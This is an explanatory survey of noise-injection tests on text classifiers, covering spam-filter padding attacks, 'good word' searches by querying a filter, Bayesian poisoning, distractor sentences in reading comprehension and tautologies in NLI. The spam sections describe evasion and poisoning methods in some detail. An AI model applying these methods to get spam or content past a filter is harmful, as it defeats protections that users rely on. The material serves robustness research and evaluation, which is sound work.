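# Noise-injection tests for text classifiers: what nonsensical strings do to predictions, and what training on them achieves

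## What a noise-injection test is and what it measures

A noise-injection test is an experiment on a text classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories such as spam and legitimate mail. The tester adds a meaningless string to a text, or turns the whole text into nonsense, and records what the classifier predicts. Researchers run such tests on spam filters, sentiment classifiers, detectors of machine-written text and language models that grade answers. If adding the string changes the prediction, or the prediction stays the same after the text becomes nonsense, the classifier probably relies on something other than the content its designers intended it to use.

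A modern classifier first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. A neural network then turns the sequence of tokens into one score per label, and the softmax function converts those scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Here $s_k$ is the score for label $k$. The classifier predicts the label with the highest probability, and that probability is its confidence. If a message scores 2.0 for spam and 0.6 for legitimate, the probability of spam is about 0.80, so the classifier predicts spam with about 80% confidence.

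The same probability can be written as log-odds. The log-odds of a label with probability $p$ are $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, and zero means an even chance. With two labels, the log-odds equal the difference between their scores (1.4 in this case). In a simple linear classifier, each token adds a fixed amount to the log-odds. In a deep network the contributions interact, but a tester can still measure how much a string changes the log-odds.

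Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test texts, with no noise added, that a classifier labels correctly. A classifier can score well by relying on spurious cues, which are features that occur with a label in the training data but do not make the label correct. *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad* (Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar, 2021) gives an example from SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from the other. Words such as "animal" and "outdoors" happen to be more common in pairs where it does. A classifier that relies on these words will often be right on test pairs from the same collection, so clean accuracy will not reveal that it is using them.

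### Two tests with opposite pass conditions

Attached noise leaves the original text intact, so the correct label stays the same and the predicted label should too. For example, "Are we still on for lunch? qzv xkl 7pf" is still a message about lunch. A classifier that changes its prediction when the noise is added is oversensitive.

An invalid input is a text so damaged that no label applies to it. For example, a film review scrambled until nobody can make sense of it is neither positive nor negative. Given such an input, a good classifier should spread its probability evenly over the labels, or output "invalid" if it has that option. A classifier fails this test if it keeps its original prediction with high confidence. So a report that "95% of predictions did not change" could describe a very good result or a very bad one, depending on the test.

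The notation in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) makes the difference exact. The paper assumes a labelling oracle $\mathcal{O}$, in practice a group of people, which assigns every input either its true label or the "garbage class" $\bot$. If $x \oplus z$ is the text $x$ with the noise string $z$ attached, then $\mathcal{O}(x \oplus z) = \mathcal{O}(x)$, while an invalid input $x'$ has $\mathcal{O}(x') = \bot$.

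An intermediate kind of test changes the meaning of the text but keeps it readable. *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension* (Welbl, Minervini and colleagues, 2020) tested BERT, a widely used neural network for language, on questions about a passage. When asked what Fort Caroline was renamed to after a Spanish attack, the model gave the correct answer, San Mateo, with 98% probability. Replacing "Fort Caroline" with "Robert Oppenheimer" made the question unanswerable, yet the probability of San Mateo rose to 99%.

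A model whose predictions are this hard to change can still be oversensitive. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, found both faults in the same image classifiers, which reacted too much to irrelevant changes and too little to a wide range of relevant ones. The faults can occur together because a classifier that relies on a few cues will change its output whenever those cues change and keep it when only other features change.

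Fixing one fault can even make the other worse. Tramèr and colleagues examined a digit classifier with a mathematical guarantee that, for 87% of test images, no change smaller than a fixed amount per pixel could alter the prediction. They then altered images within that limit so that human labellers saw a different digit. The classifier often kept its original prediction, as the guarantee required, and so agreed with the humans on only 60% of the images altered by an automated procedure and 12% of those altered by hand.

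I expect the same trade-off to apply to text only in part. The trouble in the digit case came from a definition of "small change" that included changes of meaning, and a random string after an intact message does not change its meaning. Welbl and colleagues also have evidence against the trade-off, since training against undersensitivity improved their models on passages with distracting sentences, which test oversensitivity.

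One objection to the invalid-input test, which Welbl and colleagues raise, is that it is unclear what to expect from a language model on unnatural text. Gupta and colleagues answer that a reliable model would choose among the labels at random and with low confidence, since nothing in the input supports any of them. The objection has some force for a classifier that only receives edited prose, but much less for a spam filter, whose input comes from strangers who have reason to break it.

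### Rubbish examples

The invalid-input test came to text from image classification. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) discussed "rubbish class" examples, inputs that a person would place in none of the available categories. They generated 10,000 images of random static and fed them to networks trained to recognise handwritten digits. They counted an error whenever a network gave any digit a probability above 0.5. One ordinary network made an error on 98.35% of the images, with an average confidence of 92.8% on its mistakes.

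Softmax is part of the explanation. Its probabilities must add up to 1, so a network with ten digit labels has to divide everything among ten digits, and it can express doubt only by dividing evenly. When Goodfellow and colleagues gave each digit an independent yes-or-no output, the error rate fell to 68%. That is an improvement, but most of the problem remained. They blamed the rest on the nearly linear behaviour of the networks: in a linear model, scores become more extreme as an input moves away from the training data, so nonsense can earn a higher score than a real digit. Radial basis function networks, which respond strongly only near particular points, made no errors on the static at all. (They also generalise poorly, which is why few people would want one as a replacement.)

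The errors were also unevenly distributed across labels. The digit network assigned 45.3% of its false positives to the digit 5 and none to 8. On a collection of small colour photographs, a similar network labelled almost half of its false positives as frogs and none as ships. A classifier can therefore have a default label for nonsense, and a tester who assumes that random noise will spread predictions evenly across the labels may be badly wrong.

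In the same month, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, obtained similar results by searching for nonsense images. Their program mutated images at random and kept those that raised the network's confidence in some category. In fewer than 50 generations it produced unrecognisable images that a digit network labelled with 99.99% confidence. Goodfellow and colleagues considered so much searching "overkill" because plain static also worked, which was a fair criticism for small datasets. But Nguyen and colleagues also attacked a network with 1,000 categories of photographs. After 20,000 generations of pixel-by-pixel mutation, the median confidence was only 21.59%, though 45 categories yielded images with at least 99%. Testing with random nonsense is therefore different from testing with nonsense found by search, and this difference comes up again with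 language models that grade answers.

In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) applied the idea of rubbish examples to language by deleting words from sentences as long as the classifier's prediction stayed the same. In *Annealing Genetic-based Preposition Substitution for Text Rubbish Example Generation*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) replaced words with prepositions. In one of their examples, "The people are standing still on the curb" became "The within are without among on the until". The classifier was 95% confident that the original sentence contradicted another sentence, and 100% confident that the altered version did.

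### What testers use as noise

The choice of noise affects what a result can mean. The common kinds are these:

- Random characters, such as "xq7vlp kkz0". The tokenizer breaks them into fragments, many of them rare in the training data.
- Random vocabulary tokens, which the tester draws from the classifier's own list. They include pieces of words and stray punctuation as well as whole words.
- Random real words, such as "ladder mauve Tuesday". The sequence means nothing, but each word may have its own association with a label.
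- Neutral filler, such as a row of full stops or a bland stock sentence.
- Shuffled text, which keeps the words and loses their order. Testers mostly use it to make invalid inputs, though a shuffled passage from elsewhere can also serve as attached noise.
- Searched strings, which a program finds by optimising against a model until the prediction moves (or, for an invalid input, until it stays put despite the damage).

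Comparing kinds of noise is often more informative than any single result. If random real words flip labels and random characters of the same length do not, the words' associations are the likely cause. If a row of full stops flips as many labels as either, the classifier may be reacting to length or format.

### Measuring the response

Let $x_1, \dots, x_n$ be the test texts and $\hat{y}(x)$ the predicted label for $x$. The flip rate is the share of texts whose predicted label changes when the tester attaches $z$:

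$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[\hat{y}(x_i \oplus z) \neq \hat{y}(x_i)\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Since the flip rate compares two predictions, it needs no correct labels. It also misses every movement that stops short of the boundary between labels. For that the tester computes the mean change in log-odds, where $\ell_k(x)$ stands for the log-odds of label $k$:

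$$\Delta_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left[\ell_k(x_i \oplus z) - \ell_k(x_i)\right]$$

Suppose a string lowers the log-odds of spam by 2. The log-odds of the message from earlier fall from 1.4 to −0.6, so its spam probability falls from 0.80 to about 0.35 and its label flips. A message with a spam probability of 0.99 drops only to about 0.93 and keeps its label. The flip rate counts only the first message, even though the string lowered the log-odds of both by the same amount.

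In a simplified example, the filter correctly labels 500 spam messages and 500 legitimate ones. The tester then appends the same string to every message. The filter's label changes from spam to legitimate for 90 messages and from legitimate to spam for 6. The flip rate is 96 out of 1,000, or 9.6%, and accuracy falls from 100% to 90.4%.

The string flipped 18% of the spam but only 1.2% of the legitimate mail, a difference that neither figure shows. If each flip were equally likely to go either way, a split at least as lopsided as 90 to 6 in that direction would occur less than once in a billion billion trials. The string appears to act as evidence for "legitimate", and a spammer could use it. However, messages near the boundary flip most easily, so if the filter was less sure about spam to begin with, a disturbance with no direction could also flip more of it. The mean change in the log-odds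 of spam, calculated separately for each group, can distinguish these explanations. Evidence for "legitimate" lowers the log-odds in both groups, whereas a general blurring moves both groups towards zero.

For invalid inputs, Gupta and colleagues use two measures. With $\pi(x)$ for the ruined version of $x$, and $N$ for the number of labels, they are:

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[\hat{y}(\pi(x_i)) = \hat{y}(x_i)\right]$$

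$$\text{mean confidence} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_k\, p_k(\pi(x_i))$$

A classifier that guesses evenly among the $N$ labels would have an agreement of about $1/N$, which is 50% for two labels and 33.3% for three. Its mean confidence should also be close to $1/N$, the lowest possible value. Both measures are important because agreement alone can mislead. A filter that labels all nonsense as spam with 99% confidence would have an agreement of 50% on the balanced test set above, the same as a filter that guesses evenly, and only its confidence would distinguish the two. On a set where 90% of the original predictions were spam, the same filter would have an agreement of 90%. If a classifier has an "invalid" option, the tester can count how often it chooses that option on ruined texts and on good ones.

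### Controls

Adding a string to a text also makes the text longer, so a sound test includes a control that adds neutral filler of equal length. The length should be equal in tokens, since ten random characters may take up far more tokens than a ten-letter word. If filler and gibberish produce the same flip rate, few of the flips are due to the string being nonsensical.

Harmless changes give another baseline. *Reasoning Inconsistencies and How to Mitigate Them in Deep Learning* (2025) reports that rewording sentences without changing their meaning altered an average of 12.9% of the labels predicted by several sentence-pair classifiers. Spam filtering is a different task, so the number does not transfer directly, but it makes a flip rate of 9.6% look less unusual. Some of the flips that a tester attributes to a strange string may occur because the classifier is also unstable under harmless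 changes.

A single random string may also contain a token that happens to be associated with a label, so a tester needs several random draws and should report how much the results vary between them. Gupta and colleagues averaged their shuffling results over five random seeds. They also reshuffled each sentence until no pair of neighbouring words from the original remained, because a random shuffle can leave most of a sentence readable. Testers should similarly try a string found by search on texts that were not used in the search.

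The test also needs to vary where the string is inserted. A string at the start of a message may affect the prediction differently from the same string in the middle or at the end, and a test that uses only one position cannot separate the string's effect from that of its position.

The classifier's length limit can also distort the results, and this is easy to miss. Suppose a classifier accepts 512 tokens and drops the rest. If a tester adds 40 tokens of noise to the front of a 500-token message, the last 28 tokens of the message are dropped. If the prediction changes, the missing ending may be the reason. If the tester adds the noise to the end instead, the classifier receives only 12 of the 40 noise tokens, and it may look robust to a string it mostly never received. The simplest remedy is to choose texts short enough that the text and the noise fit within the limit together.

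Tests that use invalid inputs also need to check that the inputs really are invalid. Li and colleagues point out that deleting words from "A fascinating and fun film" can leave "fascinating", which any reader would call positive. Gupta and colleagues had crowd workers judge 900 ruined sentences produced by nine methods. The workers marked about 80% to 100% of them as invalid, depending on the method, compared with 7.83% of untouched sentences. High agreement on the texts that are still readable is not a fault in the classifier.

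### Two ways of training on noise

The two tests have two matching remedies, and they give the model opposite lessons. In label-preserving noise training, developers attach noise to ordinary training texts and keep the original labels, so that the model learns to treat the noise as no evidence either way. In rejection training, they use invalid inputs and set the target to "invalid", "no" or "uncertain". Gupta and colleagues tried an extra "invalid" label. Feng and colleagues kept the existing labels and rewarded the model for uncertainty on a set of ruined texts $\tilde{\mathcal{X}}$, by maximising

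$$\sum_{(x,y)} \log p_y(x) + \lambda \sum_{\tilde{x} \in \tilde{\mathcal{X}}} H(p(\tilde{x}))$$

where the first sum covers the ordinary training texts and their labels, $H$ is entropy (highest when all labels are equally probable) and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term. Mixing up the recipes does harm. Noise heavy enough to make a text unreadable, combined with the original label, trains the model to be confident about nonsense.

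Rejection training dates back at least to Bromley and Denker (1993), in *Improving Rejection Performance on Handwritten Digits by Training with "Rubbish"*. Later image experiments suggest that it works best against the kind of rubbish used in training. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit network to make no errors on random static without losing accuracy on clean images, but one small optimisation step on the static still produced images that it wrongly classified as digits. Nguyen and colleagues retrained their networks with an extra category for the images their search had found. After 15 rounds, the search still found new images that the digit network classified as digits with 99.99% confidence. The photograph network improved much more, with median confidence on newly found images falling from 88.1% to 11.7%.

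Label-preserving training has a similar weakness against noise chosen by search. Goodfellow and colleagues trained digit networks on images with random changes to each pixel. The networks still misclassified between 86% and 90% of images when changes of the same maximum size were chosen to raise the error. Random changes mostly cancel out in the network's weighted sums, so training on them rarely gives the network a hard example. An attacker who can compute which way to change each pixel can make the changes add up.

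## Spam filters and messages padded with random words

By 2003, spammers were adding random words to large numbers of messages. Delio (2004), in *Random Acts of Spamness*, quoted an advertisement for a sexual stimulant that contained the words "Daphnia blue-crested fish cattle, darkorange fountain moss". Anthony Baxter, a developer of the free spam filter SpamBayes, told Delio that at least half of the spam he saw now contained a paragraph or two of such text. Until recently, he had seen it in only one or two messages a week.

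Spammers first used random padding to get past filters that compare hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint of a message's text, which the filter checks against the fingerprints of known spam. With a simple hash, changing one character produces a different fingerprint, so a spammer can make every copy look new by adding a few random characters to each. This padding is called a hash buster. Any characters will work, because the filter checks only whether two texts match.

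Statistical filters instead estimate from past mail how strongly each word points to spam, then combine the estimates. Spammers hoped that adding random words would dilute the evidence from the sales pitch. Paul Graham, a programmer whose 2002 essay *A Plan for Spam* had helped to popularise these filters, doubted it. In *So Far, So Good*, Graham (2003) wrote that random words are about as likely to occur in spam as in legitimate mail, so adding them is "mostly a wash, statistically".

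### The arithmetic of padding

A naive Bayes filter, the most popular kind at the time, assumes that words occur independently of one another within each type of mail. Under that assumption the log-odds of spam are a sum:

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{spam}\mid x)}{P(\text{legit}\mid x)} = \ln\frac{P(\text{spam})}{P(\text{legit})} + \sum_i \ln\frac{P(w_i\mid\text{spam})}{P(w_i\mid\text{legit})}$$

The first term on the right reflects how common spam is overall. Each later term is the weight of one word $w_i$, which is positive if the word is more common in spam and negative if it is more common in legitimate mail. Attaching a string $z$ only adds more terms:

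$$\ell(x \oplus z) = \ell(x) + \sum_{w \in z} \ln\frac{P(w\mid\text{spam})}{P(w\mid\text{legit})}$$

The shift therefore depends on the string alone. The same padding moves every message by the same amount, wherever the spammer puts it.

Suppose a spam message has log-odds of +6.0 and the filter blocks anything above zero. Adding twenty random words with an average weight of −0.05 lowers the score by 1.0 to +5.0, which still gives a spam probability above 99%. Adding twenty words typical of legitimate mail, at −0.4 each, lowers the score by 8.0 to −2.0. The spam probability is then about 12%, and the message gets through. A word with a weight of −0.4 is about one and a half times as common in legitimate mail as in spam, so even mildly distinctive words can be enough.

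However, the effect of random words varies by chance around the average. If their weights have a standard deviation of 0.5, the total for twenty of them has a standard deviation of about 2.2, and roughly one draw in 80 will lower the score by the 6.0 needed. A spammer who can find out which copies got past the filter can reuse the words in them.

Real filters differ from the plain sum in how they treat unknown, near-neutral and repeated words. Graham assigned a spam probability of 0.4 to words his filter had never seen, which is a weight of −0.4 if spam and legitimate mail are equally common. In a filter that added up every token, twenty meaningless strings would then work as well as twenty good words. Leaving near-neutral words out of the sum is one protection. Montanaro (2004), in *Wittel/Wu article on statistical attacks*, pointed out on the developers' mailing list that SpamBayes should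 mostly ignore words with probabilities between 0.4 and 0.6. The filter POPFile counts every occurrence of a word, and Virus Bulletin's *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack* (2006) exploited this to get spam delivered.

### Random words against chosen words

In 2004, John Graham-Cumming tested POPFile, the spam filter he wrote. *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) reports that when he added random words to a short spam message, only 0.04% of the padded copies got through. He then sent himself the same message 10,000 times, each copy with a fixed number of random words and a web bug, a remote image that notifies the sender when someone opens the message. Whenever a copy arrived, he trained a second, "evil" filter on its padding. This feedback produced a small set of words that could get the spam past his filter.

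The successful words included "Berkshire" and "Marriott". One contributor to the mailing-list thread *spam classification breaker* guessed that he had attended a conference in Berkshire and stayed at a Marriott hotel. Such words are good for one person's filter and useless against most others, which made the attack expensive. But a spammer could also guess them without sending 10,000 messages. In the same thread, Graham-Cumming (2004) said that he had collected the uncommon words that appeared near his email address on the web, and that his filter treated around 40% of them as purely legitimate. (Blocking remote images does nothing against that.)

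In *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, Wittel and Wu (2004) tested two other filters and got a more worrying result. They trained SpamBayes on 3,000 spam and 3,000 legitimate messages from public collections, and trained CRM114 only on the ones of these it misclassified. They then padded one short advertisement for anti-spyware software with between 10 and 400 words, making 1,000 copies at each length. Some copies received random dictionary words, and others received common English words from a list with no obviously spammy ones.

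When the copies were padded with 100 dictionary words, SpamBayes labelled none of the 1,000 legitimate, but it labelled 978 "unsure". With 100 common words, it labelled 943 legitimate. Dictionary words had a similar effect only at about four times the length, with 858 copies labelled legitimate at 400 words. Adding the unpadded advertisement to the training data helped only a little, and 735 copies with 100 common words were still labelled legitimate.

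CRM114 caught every copy, and adding common words raised its median spam score. The filter uses sequences of words as well as single words, and Wittel and Wu suspected that the padding contained sequences it associated with spam. Their explanation is plausible, because a random list of ordinary words contains few ordinary phrases.

The SpamBayes result depended heavily on the training mail. The advertisement had very little header information, which most such filters use, and the training collections belonged to no single person. Meyer (2004), in *Wittel/Wu article on statistical attacks*, reran the common-word test on similar public mail, and 781 of 1,000 copies with 100 added words passed as legitimate. After he trained the filter on his own mail, none passed at any padding length, although many were classified as "unsure". In two of his three training schemes, the longest padding produced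 more spam verdicts than moderate padding. Both experiments padded a single message, so their thousands of copies show how the random choice of words affected the verdict but reveal little about how other spam would fare.

*Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) reports a much larger test. Lowd and Meek trained two filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled and tested them on another 10,000. One was naive Bayes, and the other was a maximum entropy filter, which also adds up word weights but sets them directly to separate spam from legitimate mail. They scaled the weights so that the median blocked spam message lay 1 above the threshold. Adding words whose weights total −1 therefore gets half of the blocked spam through.

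| How the spammer chooses words | Words needed, naive Bayes | Words needed, maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a dictionary | no number suffices on average | no number suffices on average |
| Most frequent words in ordinary English | 898 to 1,920 | 845 to 2,110 |
| Words frequent in ordinary English and rare in spam | 112 to 257 | 149 to 735 |
| First good words found by querying the filter | 59 (3,083 queries) | 20 (4,262 queries) |
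| Best words found by querying the filter | 29 (61,982 queries) | 9 (68,987 queries) |

The ranges cover four collections of English text. Random words had a positive average weight, so padding with them made a message look more like spam. Lowd and Meek explained that so much spam already contained random words that a random word had become mild evidence of spam.

To build the simplest kind of searched string, the spammer first uses queries to find a sensitive test message. The spammer starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it accepts, then changes the accepted one word by word until the filter blocks it. That version lies just on the spam side of the boundary. The spammer then adds each dictionary word to it in turn, and any word that makes the filter accept it is a good word.

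The maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes on ordinary mail, but it was easier to beat by adding good words. Its strongest good word moved the median blocked spam 63% of the way to the threshold, compared with 13% for naive Bayes. When Lowd and Meek retrained the maximum entropy filter with a stronger penalty on large weights, attackers needed 60% to 100% more words, though the filter remained more vulnerable than naive Bayes.

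### Retraining and its side effect

One remedy is to train the filter on padded spam. Before retraining, naive Bayes blocked 87% less spam when it was padded with words from the best-word lists, and maximum entropy blocked 99.9% less. Lowd and Meek then added 5,000 recent messages, with the spam padded, to the training data and duplicated them to increase their influence. After retraining, both filters blocked about as much padded spam as they had originally blocked without padding, and they blocked no less ordinary spam than before.

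The retrained filter's recovery is impressive, but the test was fairly easy. The padding in the retest came from the same lists of 1,000 words as the padding in the training data, and Lowd and Meek chose the number of duplicates by looking at test performance. A spammer could query the retrained filter and compile a new list. Lowd and Meek "assume (and hope!)" that filters can retrain faster than spammers can search.

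Retraining also makes the filter more likto block legitimate mail, because only the spam contains the padding. Suppose the word "meeting" occurs in 1% of legitimate messages and 0.5% of spam, which gives it a weight of −0.7. Spammers start using it as padding, it rises to 4% of spam, and after retraining its weight is +1.4. Five words that changed in the same way would have lowered a business email's score by 3.5 before retraining, but would raise it by 6.9 afterwards, probably enough to block the email.

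This is one form of Bayesian poisoning, the corruption of a filter through the mail it trains on. Graham-Cumming's review describes a 2004 experiment in which Stern, Mason and Shepherd added common English words to the spam used for training and testing. The filter's precision, the share of messages it labels spam that are spam, fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another. Label-preserving noise training avoids the problem if developers add the same noise to both classes, because the weights of the padding words then move towards zero. Stern and colleagues proposed a more direct method, which is to ignore common words or move their spam probability towards 0.5. Both approaches also remove any real evidence those words carried.

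Poisoning can also make a filter miss more spam. Graham-Cumming trained a naive Bayes filter that learned from its own verdicts, and sent it spam whose body was one random eight-letter string, such as "HLAHEJGE". Each string was new, so none became useful evidence, but together they enlarged the pool of spam and made every real spam word a smaller part of it. The share of real spam that the filter caught fell from 99.80% to just under 97%. The attack took 341,700 junk messages and let through 101 more pieces of spam, or about 3,400 junk messages for each. Graham-Cumming called it impractical, and deleting rarely seen words from the filter's database would defeat it.

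### Training against missing words

Another remedy tries to stop the filter from depending on any small set of words. Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, trained a linear classifier on the assumption that an opponent would delete the $K$ most useful features from each message. In spam, a feature is typically the presence or frequency of a word, and a spammer who writes "V1agra" has in effect deleted "Viagra". The training problem is

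$$\min_w\; \tfrac{1}{2}\|w\|^2 + C\sum_i \left[1 - y_i\, w\cdot x_i + s_i\right]_+$$

where $x_i$ holds the features of message $i$, $y_i$ is +1 for spam and −1 for legitimate mail, and $w$ holds the weights. The brackets turn negative values into zero, and $C$ sets the penalty for errors. Without $s_i$, this is a support vector machine, a standard linear classifier. The new term $s_i$ is the combined contribution of the $K$ features that most support the correct label, so the classifier has to get the message right without them.

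Two filters can give a spam message the same score of +6 in different ways. One might get +5 from a single word and +1 from another, while the other gets +1 from each of six words. If the spammer removes the highest-scoring word, the first filter's score drops to +1 and the second's only to +5, so training against deletion favours the second filter.

Globerson and Roweis tested the method on a public collection of 4,601 emails with 57 features and on 5,000 emails from one author's mailbox with 185 features. They trained on only 50 messages at a time and tested on 300. On the public collection, their classifier made fewer errors than the support vector machine even when no features were deleted, possibly because the support vector machine overfits such small samples. On the private mail, their classifier did better until about 20 features were deleted, after which both classifiers did no better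 than always predicting the more common class.

They did not test padding, which adds words instead of removing them. The method should still help somewhat, because it also spreads the evidence for legitimate mail across more words, leaving fewer with the large negative weights that Lowd and Meek's search exploits. A spammer who can add enough weaker good words could still get through.

### A small test on text messages in 2026

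More recent work has examined similar questions in neural networks. Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026), in *Evasion Attacks*, trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on a public collection of 5,574 text messages. On 558 unaltered test messages, it caught 66 of 71 spam messages and wrongly flagged 2 of 487 legitimate ones, an accuracy of 98.75%. They then altered a few of the spam messages, first replacing characters ("netw0rk cust0mer"), then adding stray spaces, and finally appending a harmless phrase such as "Thanks for your time."

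No message changed from spam to legitimate, and most of the spam probabilities stayed high. The only large change was in a spam message that DistilBERT had missed in its original form. The character substitutions raised its spam probability from near 0 to nearly 1.

The test shows very little about padding. The phrase was always added last, on top of the other changes, so its effect alone is unknown. It was also short: in the naive Bayes example above, four words at −0.4 each would only lower the message's score from +6.0 to +4.4. And a handful of messages is too few to rule out a high flip rate. Even if ten randomly chosen messages had all kept their labels, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 26%. Appending only the phrase to all 66 spam messages that DistilBERT caught would have been a much better test, because if none had flipped, the true rate would plausibly be no higher than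 about 4%. Hummel and colleagues recommend a larger set of messages and a count of label flips as the next step.

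## Irrelevant text appended to sentences and passages

Between 2017 and 2020, three groups of researchers appended irrelevant text to large sets of test items. One group used reading-comprehension passages, another used pairs of sentences and the third used tweets. They left the rest of each item unchanged, so the correct answers stayed the same.

### Distractor sentences in reading comprehension

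*Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) uses SQuAD, a collection of 107,785 questions about paragraphs from Wikipedia. Each answer is a span, an unbroken run of words in the paragraph. The usual score is F1, which combines the share of predicted words that are correct with the share of correct words that the system predicted. A system that answers "Elway" when the correct answer is "John Elway" scores 67 out of 100.

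Jia and Liang gave a neural network called BiDAF a paragraph and asked it which quarterback was 38 years old in Super Bowl XXXIII. It correctly answered John Elway. When they added the sentence "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV" to the paragraph, BiDAF changed its answer to Jeff Dean, even though the sentence concerns a different person, number and game.

Their main method, AddSent, builds such sentences in four steps:

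1. A program changes the meaning of the question by swapping words for antonyms and names or numbers for similar ones. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes a question about NBC and foreign television.
2. It takes a fake answer of the same type as the real one from a fixed list covering 26 types. In this case the fake answer is "Central Park".
3. About 50 rules combine the two into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
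4. Crowd workers correct the grammar and discard any sentence that contradicts the real answer.

AddSent chooses from up to five versions of a sentence. It runs the model on each one and keeps the version that produces the worst answer. A variant called AddOneSent picks a version at random, without running the model.

AddAny appends a string of ten words chosen by search, with no requirement that they be grammatical. It starts with random common words and goes through the positions one at a time. At each position, it tries 20 common words and every word of the question, and keeps the word that lowers the model's expected F1 the most. AddCommon runs the same search without the question words.

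Jia and Liang ran all four methods on 1,000 questions, using single-model and ensemble versions of two networks, BiDAF and Match-LSTM. An ensemble combines several trained copies of a network.

| Added text | Average F1 of the four systems |
|---|---|
| None | 75.7 |
| Common words found by search (AddCommon) | 46.1 |
| Random choice of distractor sentence (AddOneSent) | 43.4 |
| Worst of up to five distractor sentences (AddSent) | 31.3 |
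| Common and question words found by search (AddAny) | 6.7 |

They also ran AddSent on twelve systems they had not used while developing it. Across all sixteen systems, the average score fell from 75.4 to 36.4. People scored 92.6 on the original paragraphs and 89.2 with a randomly chosen distractor. They scored 79.5 on AddSent, but it counts the worst result over several versions, so a single careless mistake lowers the score.

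The four systems largely took their answers from the text that best matched the words of the question, and the distractor matched better. When a distractor made a system fail, the wrong answer came from the added sentence 96.6% of the time. The systems also did better when the question repeated a phrase from the original paragraph. Among the questions that the BiDAF ensemble still answered correctly, 41.5% shared a run of four words with the original paragraph, compared with 21.0% of those it got wrong.

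Jia and Liang call this "overstability", because the systems did not detect that changing a few words had changed a sentence's meaning. The same systems were also oversensitive by the definition used for attached noise, and both faults come from relying on word matching.

The gibberish from AddAny did the most damage, but it did much less to models the search had not targeted. Strings built against the single BiDAF model cut its F1 to 4.8, while the BiDAF ensemble still scored 46.4 on them and the single Match-LSTM model scored 58.4. Both word-sequence methods used search, so their results don't show the effect of ten random words.

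Choosing an answer span is a form of classification in which the labels are positions in the passage. BiDAF gives each word in the passage a score for being the first word of the answer and uses softmax to turn the scores into probabilities. It chooses the last word in the same way. An appended sentence adds new positions, which take probability away from the old ones. Suppose the correct first word has a probability of 0.80, and the appended sentence contains a word whose score is higher by 1. If the other scores stay the same, the probability of the correct word drops to about 0.25 and the new word gets about 0.69.

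A distractor sentence appended to a SQuAD passage gives the system new answer spans to choose from, whereas a sentiment classifier's labels are fixed. The size of the drop on SQuAD is therefore a poor guide to how appended text would affect a sentiment classifier. But any classifier can rely on matching words, and appended text can disturb that cue without adding a new label.

### Tautologies added to sentence pairs

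In natural language inference, a classifier reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference* (Naik, Ravichander and colleagues, 2018) begins with an analysis of a sample of 100 errors made by a strong model on MultiNLI, a collection of such pairs from several genres. Of these errors, 29 involved word overlap. The model tended to predict entailment when the two sentences shared many words and neutral when they shared few. Another 13 errors involved words such as "no" and "not", which made the model more likely to predict contradiction.

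They then built three tests by adding tautologies to every pair in the MultiNLI development set. The first adds "and true is true" to the end of the hypothesis, and the second adds "and false is not true". The third adds "and true is true" five times to the end of the premise. Joining a statement to one that is always true leaves its truth unchanged:

$$h \wedge \text{True} \equiv h$$

The premise therefore entails the longer hypothesis exactly when it entails the original, and the same holds for contradiction and neutrality.

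The added text is unlike normal speech, so readers might look for a hidden meaning in it. To check, Naik and colleagues asked three people to label altered pairs. These labels matched the original ones for 91% of pairs in the first test and 85% in the third, which is similar to the agreement on ordinary MultiNLI pairs.

The six models tested all compress each sentence in a pair into a fixed-length list of numbers before comparing the two. The table shows accuracy for four of them (two published systems and two simple baselines) and the average for all six. Guessing would score about 33%.

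| Model | No addition | "and true is true" | "and false is not true" | Five tautologies on the premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and Bansal's network | 74.2 | 47.2 | 39.5 | 48.2 |
| Chen and colleagues' ensemble | 73.7 | 58.3 | 52.4 | 63.7 |
| BiLSTM, a basic network that reads in both directions | 70.2 | 57.0 | 51.4 | 49.7 |
| Sum of word vectors, ignoring order | 63.5 | 53.6 | 43.7 | 48.0 |
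| Average of all six | 70.5 | 53.3 | 47.2 | 52.8 |

The network with the highest clean accuracy had the lowest accuracy on both tests that added four or five words to the hypothesis, so clean accuracy would have been a poor basis for choosing a model robust to such additions.

False neutrals increased, but false contradictions did not, although Naik and colleagues had expected "not" to produce them. In the first test, false neutrals rose from 38.5% to 83.2% of the BiLSTM's errors. Naik and colleagues attribute this to the models treating shared words as a sign of entailment, because the tautology reduced the proportion of shared words. For example, if all six words of a hypothesis occur in the premise, adding four words that are absent from the premise lowers the overlap to 60%.

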